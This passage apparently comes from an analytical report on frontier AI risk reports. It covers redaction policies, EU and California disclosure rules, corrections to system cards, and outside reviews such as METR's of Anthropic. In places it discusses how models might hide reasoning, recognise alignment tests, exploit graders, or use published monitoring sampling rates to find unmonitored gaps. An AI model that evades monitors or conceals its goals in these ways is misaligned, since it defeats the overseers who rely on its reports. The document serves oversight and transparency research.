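- to comply with the law or with contracts
- to protect intellectual property and other confidential business information
- to keep the public safe from people who would exploit the information
- to protect individuals' privacy.

Anthropic writes that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so the list doesn't rule anything out. The four are also broad. A company can give itself a contractual reason by signing a confidentiality agreement, and almost any embarrassing fact about a business is also confidential business information. The policy says Anthropic will aim to minimise redactions, but the rule for its own staff doesn't include the April test of weighing a secret against the public benefit.

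Anthropic must reveal the existence of each redaction in the public version, but it only aims to give a brief justification, and it warns that many of these justifications will be very general. A notice of a few words could therefore meet the rule and leave readers unable to judge how much the missing text matters.

Anthropic's policy calls a Risk Report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgment, and staff who have read the full text can object if they think the public version is significantly redacted. For sufficiently capable models, the finding triggers an outside review. For other models, Anthropic can publish a significantly redacted report without that review and still comply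 with the policy.

### The incident missing from the August report

The August 2026 Risk Report is the best-documented case of a significant cut to a public report. Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and staff asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic published it with the report.

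The review began by stating the obvious conflict of interest, that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's account of Claude models. Its overall verdict was favourable, with three criticisms. First, one section of the draft was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was, in the review's assessment, among the most informative about the alignment of its models. According to the review, an abstract account would have been possible, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".

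Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. More time would apparently not have changed the redaction. Mowshowitz places the redacted incident in the part of the report about monitoring the internal use of models, and worries that it might be worse than the failures Anthropic described.

A model's opinion is weak evidence of how important an incident was. Anthropic chose the model's instructions and access, and 24 minutes is a short time even for a model that reads quickly. But readers learned more from the review than the redaction rule requires Anthropic to disclose. With an ordinary notice, they would have known only that text was missing, and could reasonably have assumed it was a technical detail. Now they know that at least one reader with access to the full record thought it important. Anthropic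 deserves credit for publishing that criticism when it could have redacted it too.

The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". This disclosure took one sentence and let readers see that the rating was a close call, without giving away any secrets.

A report can also leave information out without redacting it. Anthropic described several failures in its own safety processes, including one that exposed models' written reasoning during grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. The exposure affected an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the failures it described a "representative sample", so there were others. Because it never wrote those up for the report, they don't count as redactions and it has no duty to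 mark them. A count of the failures it considered, sorted by severity, would let readers judge whether the sample is representative.

### Versions for regulators

Some public and confidential versions now exist because the law requires them. The two main sets of rules are the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026.

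| Document | Who receives it | When | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | The European AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 working days later if the Office accepts an interim report | Only what national security law requires |
| Summary of the EU report | The public | Where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken protections, and sensitive commercial information |
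| California transparency report | The public | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break the law |
| California summary of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same as for the transparency report |

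The AI Office should therefore learn more than the public does. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would stop holding, informed by recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. This account comes close to the reasoning that the Astra system card lacks. Publishing the conditions would be especially useful, because outsiders could then watch for them. For example, if OpenAI's case depended on a low rate of working jailbreaks, people who find jailbreaks would know when the case might no longer hold.

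OpenAI describes the EU Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document under two names, which is confusing because the European version goes to a regulator almost in full, while the Californian one is public. The Californian version is likely to be the system card, since California's act lets a developer put the required information in a larger document. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement, but the act does not entitle the public to the assessments themselves.

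California's rule is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it allows redactions only for the reasons it lists. The developer must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves the evidence of any improper redaction.

The summaries of risk from internal use are the least visible of these documents. They cover models that a company may never release, and the act exempts the summaries from public records requests. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't mention them, and it covers internal use only in some cases involving the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Anthropic covers some internal models in its Risk Reports, which is how the public learned of its unreleased Model 2.

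The European report also has to stay current. OpenAI promises to update it if something materially undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, such as further training or a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception is the weakest, because a planned release can slip and people may keep using the old model long after the new one appears.

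New York's RAISE Act does not yet require any reports, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework gives the Californian and European rules as examples of those it was written to meet.

Anthropic also keeps its legal documents separate from its Risk Reports. It says the Risk Reports may meet some regulatory requirements but aren't designed to meet them all. Its system card for Mythos Preview covers tests under both the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. So someone checking whether Anthropic has met a legal duty should not rely on the Risk Report alone.

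### Late, disputed and corrected versions

Before these laws took effect, a developer could publish late or not at all with little consequence. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A late report on a new frontier model would breach California's act, although a developer could still argue that a model is neither new nor substantially modified.

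A year later, Anthropic faced a dispute over whether it had published a discussion that its own policy required. Whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, the policy required it to explain how the new model changed the report's analysis. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. The AI news site gentic.news covered an allegation that the required discussion was missing.

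The allegation looks weak. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, which may not count as public deployment. Its report on the model's alignment risk also has the same date as the announcement. The February report covered weapons and automated research as well, so a critic could still say the analysis of those threats was too thin. The policy allowed Anthropic to put that analysis in the system card, but didn't specify how much it had to contain.

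The critics' article also treats version 3.0 of the policy as the one in force, but version 3.1 had replaced it on 2 April. This probably made little difference, because Anthropic described the changes as minor. Seven weeks after the dispute began, Anthropic revised the rule in version 3.3. The comparison now includes models analysed in system cards and elsewhere, as well as those in the latest Risk Report. The rule still depends on the phrase "publicly deploy", so the same argument could arise over the next limited release.

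Corrections are more common than disputes, and a dated change log makes them visible. The log for the Astra system card has six entries from September 2026 alone. In one, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. In another, it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded or monitored. OpenAI said this was "to reduce confusion", but the entry doesn't include the chart's results, so a reader who never saw the original can't tell whether it was misleading or just unwelcome to OpenAI.

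Anthropic's logs include some larger errors. A day after announcing Mythos Preview, it removed a misattributed quotation from the system card and corrected its account of outside findings. In June, it corrected what the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said about alignment risk, because the executive summary contradicted the body. An error in the summary does the most harm, since many people read nothing else. In the same log entry, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had described a grading change for one test before applying it to the published scores.

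A useful entry gives the old text, the new text and the reason. It should also state whether the decision-makers had the wrong version, because a typo in the public copy matters much less than a mistake in the report that supported the launch. None of these entries includes that information.

Some corrections appear in a different document from the one they correct. Anthropic revised the February verdict on weapons in its August Risk Report, so a reader who opens only the February report could miss the change. On 8 May, METR (2026) published an updated review of the February report based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version, which readers couldn't yet see. METR explained how its own two versions differed and promised a further update if Anthropic's final text affected its opinions.

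### Secrecy, subpoenas and the temptation to write less

Developers have good reason to keep parts of these reports secret, because a working jailbreak or a missing step in making a weapon could help an attacker at once. Anthropic's description of its internal monitoring is a harder case. Its August report disclosed that one monitor checks a 25% sample of the exchanges in which a common type of coding agent might take an action with real impact, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Critics need these figures. Mowshowitz used the published description to object that Anthropic doesn't monitor steps in which a model uses no tools, where it might still plan something harmful.

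But a misaligned model could use the same figures to work out when it isn't being monitored, and future models may well train on the published report. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps, but when it asked several models to guess the monitors' most important weaknesses, none named the simple ways to disable the monitors. That is a reason to keep those methods out of public documents. The sampling rates are probably safer to publish, as long as the choice of what to check is random.

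The reasons for withholding information are weaker when disclosure would mainly cause embarrassment or legal trouble, and legal trouble has become more likely. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

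Members of Congress have asked for similar material without a subpoena. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that it said Anthropic had not fully answered. It asked which models and time period a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had covered, whether the three security incidents found were the only ones, what instructions the models had been given, and what their reasoning showed. A company can leave such a letter partly unanswered much more easily than it can refuse a subpoena.

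An investigator looking for deception will compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote internally. The company can reduce the difference by publishing more or, more easily, by recording less internally. A lawyer might suggest replacing "we can't rule out that the model helps attackers" with "evaluation is continuing", or giving the bad news to executives in a meeting. The public version would then match the internal one, but the people making the launch decision would have a less informative report.

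Outsiders cannot directly tell whether a developer has softened its internal report, because a softened report would look the same to them as one that accurately described low risk. GovAI considers Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely depend on self-reporting.

The law also gives developers reasons to write detailed reports and to disclose what they find. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A detailed internal report showing why staff believed what they published is a good defence under that rule, and much better than a vague one. The clearest recent example of legal pressure leading to disclosure is the November prospectus amendment in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. Investors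 can sue over a prospectus that omits an important fact, which probably helps explain why the statement appeared there.

Authors can help with this by dating each judgment, keeping observations apart from speculation, and recording why they rejected the more worrying reading of a result. An investigator may still quote "we can't rule this out", but readers will find what staff did about it in the next sentence.

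In its August Risk Report, Anthropic openly described failures it could have kept private, but it published the report two months before the commission confirmed the subpoenas. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. If it lists fewer process failures, readers will have to work out whether Anthropic made fewer mistakes or recorded fewer of them.

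## Judging a report from outside

Outsiders who haven't seen the internal report can still check whether the published conclusion follows from the published evidence. This takes more patience than expertise, because most of the work is finding the few sentences the argument depends on.

### A procedure for reading a conclusion

1. Copy out the exact claim. "The model is below the threshold", "the safeguards are good enough" and "the remaining risk is low" are different claims and need different evidence.
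2. List the evidence for it, including how many questions, experts or attempts there were and which version of the model the developer tested.
3. Write down what else has to be true for this evidence to support the claim. Developers often leave this unstated, so the reader may have to supply it.
4. Look for a result that would have changed the conclusion. If the developer would have reached the same conclusion whatever the tests found, the tests aren't evidence for it.
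5. Note what the developer withheld, and ask whether the claim would still stand if the missing material were unfavourable.

At each step, it helps to mark whether the public can check the answer or has to take the developer's word for it.

The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) helps with the first two steps. For each of five main types of safety claim, it lists the materials needed to check the claim and what developers usually leave out. One type that is easy to overlook is the claim that the tests were sufficient to support a release decision, which can be wrong even if the developer reports every score accurately.

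### An example: Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent commentary on the forum LessWrong, examines the public evidence and agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but finds several weaknesses in Anthropic's case.

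| Step | What is public | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos 5.1 can't replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need | The wording, against Anthropic's policy |
| Expert evidence | In red-teaming, the model lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice | Roughly how many experts took part, but not whether their judgments were right |
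| Automated evidence | Results on a task about modelling and designing RNA sequences | The limits on time and computing, but not how much they held the model back |
| Link to the claim | A team whose model lacks these abilities still needs the specialist | The logic, but not whether the testers got the model's best work |
| Result that would count against it | An RNA score that kept rising as the model got more computing | Nothing, until Anthropic publishes scores at several budgets |
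| Withheld | The private data behind the determination | Nothing, because Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of this risk |

A model below CB-2 can still be dangerous. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

Most of the case rests on the experts. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Suppose one expert in four could get specialist-level help from the model. Three experts chosen at random would all fail 42% of the time, and nine would all fail about 8% of the time. Failure by three experts is therefore weak evidence that nobody could get such help, however good the experts' judgment.

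A different problem with the RNA task is that the human participants may have had more resources than the model. Anthropic told them to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The commentary prices those tokens at $50 and a suitable researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Wages and tokens alone would give a ratio of six to fifteen, so the estimate presumably includes some cost for the model's other computing.

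It is also fair to compare the budgets by amount of text, and a million tokens is far more than anyone could write in three hours. But models often do better on hard tasks with larger budgets, and this task doesn't appear to be saturated. Anthropic could settle the matter by showing how the score changes as the budget grows, since the objection fails if the score has stopped rising by a million tokens.

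For some other risks, such as autonomy, Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model. For weapons, the evidence is mostly subjective, and the public has no independent opinion on it. SecureBio has already given such an opinion on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, with access to the private data behind the determination and answers to its follow-up questions. The commentary calls for the same review with each major release. This seems proportionate, since a reviewer could read the experts' notes without running new experiments.

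### What comparisons of many reports have found

McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test works and who grades it, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Some criteria cover details that developers rarely publish, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether they disagreed about them.

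Three researchers, two of them at GovAI, then applied the standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes their method. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three settled any differences. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped write the standard, so they weren't neutral about which details matter, but their reasons for each score are public.

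OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one troubleshooting test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Combined, the best examples from all the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. The developers could therefore have improved their reports a good deal just by adopting one another's reporting practices.

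The missing details sometimes changed what a result meant. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but OpenAI had used an easier format with a single correct answer. When SecureBio later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind's results showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models, but not how it compared with people. Adding published expert scores showed that it beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder format on at least one test.

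No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest partial remedies for the first two omissions. For example, a developer can publish one question with the pathogen's name removed, and let an outsider confirm the elicitation details that the developer wants to keep secret. Developers have less excuse for the third omission, because stating what evidence would have raised the risk rating helps an attacker very little.

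The sample is small and more than a year old. Judging by the biology section of the Astra system card, reporting has improved. Readers could see what would have changed the verdict on each test, but still not what would have changed the overall verdict.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety. The companion post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives o3 as an example. OpenAI reported four tests of biology knowledge and troubleshooting. It called the first nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping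 novices, and it didn't explain what result would have shown that they had crossed that threshold.

His argument is strongest on this missing link, which anyone can verify by reading the report. He also argued that companies elicit too little from their models, citing Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. He acknowledged that this shortfall is harder to establish from outside, because companies don't share enough to show how large it is. OpenAI has since avoided the biology question by treating later models as High.

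How well outsiders can judge a report also depends on the kind of test it uses. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these the only results that outsiders can interpret clearly, because example questions are usually available. But strong models saturate question sets first. As developers replace them with red-teaming and expert opinion, the evidence may become more relevant to the real threat but harder for the public to check, as it did with Mythos 5.1.

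### What the indices measure

Two well-known indices score whole companies rather than individual conclusions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third in a series that began in October 2023 with 100 indicators and ten companies. For the first edition, researchers collected public information, scored it and let the companies contest the scores. In 2024, 14 companies submitted their own transparency reports. Some of the reports disclosed new information, and companies set up internal processes to produce them. This is good evidence that outside scoring can get developers to publish more, but an indicator records only whether a company disclosed something, not whether the information is correct or a launch decision was sound.

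The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also asks experts to judge quality. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that there were seven experts.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
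|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Most companies got a higher grade for sharing information than for assessing risk, and none got a lower one. The two areas use different indicators, so small gaps mean little, but the pattern is consistent with publishing being easier than finding out whether a model is dangerous. The three leading companies all received a C+ for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first among them because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers.

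An overall grade is a poor guide to any one report. It combines matters as different as governance and current harms, and the institute has strong views on the companies it grades. In November, the institute criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The grades are most useful for showing which developers publish enough for the five-step procedure to work.

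### Reviewers who see the private version

Readers can close some gaps only if they have access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a review with such access. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October. It saw the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples from the alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold.

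METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misaligned plans in its reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such plans out, and one of the report's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

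Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No public reader could have found this error, and Anthropic's own staff apparently hadn't found it before METR asked for those details.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, and it agreed with Anthropic's verdict on each of the nine pathways to harm. It still had three significant objections to the final version:

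- Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without ever having to reason about them in writing.
- It might recognise the alignment tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had since improved its report. One of the remaining minor issues, according to METR, was that the report didn't specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had noticed the same omission in other reports, as had Reed and colleagues.

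METR judged Anthropic's redactions small, properly marked and justified by the reasons given. METR also suggested adding some information about how Opus 4 differed from neighbouring models, which it considered important to the argument, and Anthropic did so.

METR disclosed limits in its own review. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. It wanted to interview staff who hadn't seen the company's answers to its list, but had interviewed only one by publication. Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the assessors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. A reader should look for all three before giving an outside review much weight.

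METR has since reviewed at least three more Anthropic documents.

| Published | What METR reviewed | View of the conclusion | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model may recognise tests, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February Risk Report | Agreed that the risk was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
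| November 2026 | Automated research, August Risk Report | Agreed that the risk was low | The models may already have crossed the early warning threshold |

The harshest verdict came in May, when METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The staff survey at the centre of the argument was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

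METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR (2026) had made a similar point in March, writing that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning is sensible for a model that is already out, but nobody has such evidence before a launch. Both reviews therefore suggest that Anthropic's written case was weaker at release than METR's eventual agreement makes it look.

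The latest review came closest to contradicting Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its prospectus amendment that it had met the threshold. The announcement doesn't prove METR right about July, since Anthropic relied partly on models it expected to build. But it is a good sign that METR, which had extensive private data, was focusing on the right issue.

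For this review, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is a workable compromise because readers at least learn when redactions affect the findings.

### When Anthropic has to get a review

Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is significantly redacted. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the automated-research threshold. GovAI calls this first condition "a very high bar". All four METR reviews examined models that Anthropic had not placed over the threshold, so this rule did not require any of those reviews.

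The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also force a review. Since 29 April 2026, it has been able to request a public or private one and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy page. By August 2026, the Trust had not requested a review, which may mean only that voluntary reviews were already under way. Without an example, outsiders have little idea what would prompt a request.

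The rules on who may review are fairly strict:

- Reviewers need substantial experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead.
- The organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the people doing the work or their superiors, who also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.
- Reviewers should have reasons to be candid. A team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies doesn't qualify.

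Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It can remove material from their copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It may divide the sections among several reviewers, but at least one reviewer must see each section. The reviewers assess the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

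These terms are good, but two features weaken them. Reviewers start work around the time executives approve the report, although Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see it. Anthropic also largely controls whether a review is compulsory, because only highly capable models require one and Anthropic alone decides which models qualify.

Anthropic made its November determination without finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the automated-research threshold, so it could argue that its next Risk Report covers no "highly capable" model and needs no outside review. Skipping the review would follow the policy's wording but defeat its purpose, since the policy's summary of plans for this threshold includes outside review of the Risk Reports. Anthropic could remove the doubt by announcing the reviewer before it publishes the report.

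About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A company could pass that check even if its report were poorly reasoned.

### Whether a developer can assess itself

People who value the longer reports say that nobody can criticise an argument until somebody writes it down. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but now says he was wrong, because the August one contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. He adds that this holds only if Anthropic isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, by another outside reader, summarises the 2025 report and urges others in the field to regularly read such reports and record where they disagree.

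Critics object that the developer still chooses the tests, interprets them, decides what to publish and benefits from a favourable verdict. Admitting small faults can even make the final reassurance more persuasive. The developer can also change the standard. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a company can revise its promises when they become hard to keep, an honest report that it kept them is less reassuring.

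METR endorsed the overall risk rating in all four of its reviews, so Anthropic's self-assessment has not been wildly wrong where METR has checked it. But METR also found a mistaken answer about training, a miscounted survey and a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. The mistaken answer made the case for safety look stronger than it was, and the miscount probably did too, if a "no" in the survey meant that the model couldn't do a researcher's job.

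The four agreements are also a limited record. They come from one reviewer and one developer and cover only sabotage and automated research. In the 2025 review, METR set aside several doubts because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much harm. A developer can correctly rate a weak model's risk as "low" even with faulty reasoning, but getting the rating right will become harder as models improve.

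Critics learned that Anthropic's contractor platforms were missing biological filters only because Anthropic disclosed it, as The Next Web reported. Outside readers couldn't have found the gap in the February report, however carefully they read it. Finding such a gap takes someone with access to the company's systems and permission to examine areas the report doesn't cover.

The evidence so far suggests that the franker reports have made scrutiny possible, but mainly for people with private access. Public readers can find a weak inference, as the commentary on Mythos 5.1 did, but they then have to wait for the developer to supply the missing number, and they can rarely overturn a conclusion themselves. This is a reason to keep the reports, and also a reason not to let the developer decide who checks them.

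Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether the arguments in those analyses are adequate, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let governments block risky training.

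After its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests last summer, Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review with METR. Examining incidents is a useful addition because the reviewer starts from what went wrong rather than from the developer's argument that things are fine. But Anthropic arranged this review too, and could have decided against it.

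A legal requirement would stop developers from skipping reviews or choosing only friendly reviewers. It would not produce evidence that nobody has, such as a reliable test for a model that hides its abilities, and an assessor chosen by the government could be less expert than METR or under political pressure. The requirement would also need to allow enough time for a review. METR's reviews of the February and August Risk Reports appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the reports. Amodei has suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which is roughly enough time for one such review if the reviewers start on the first day.
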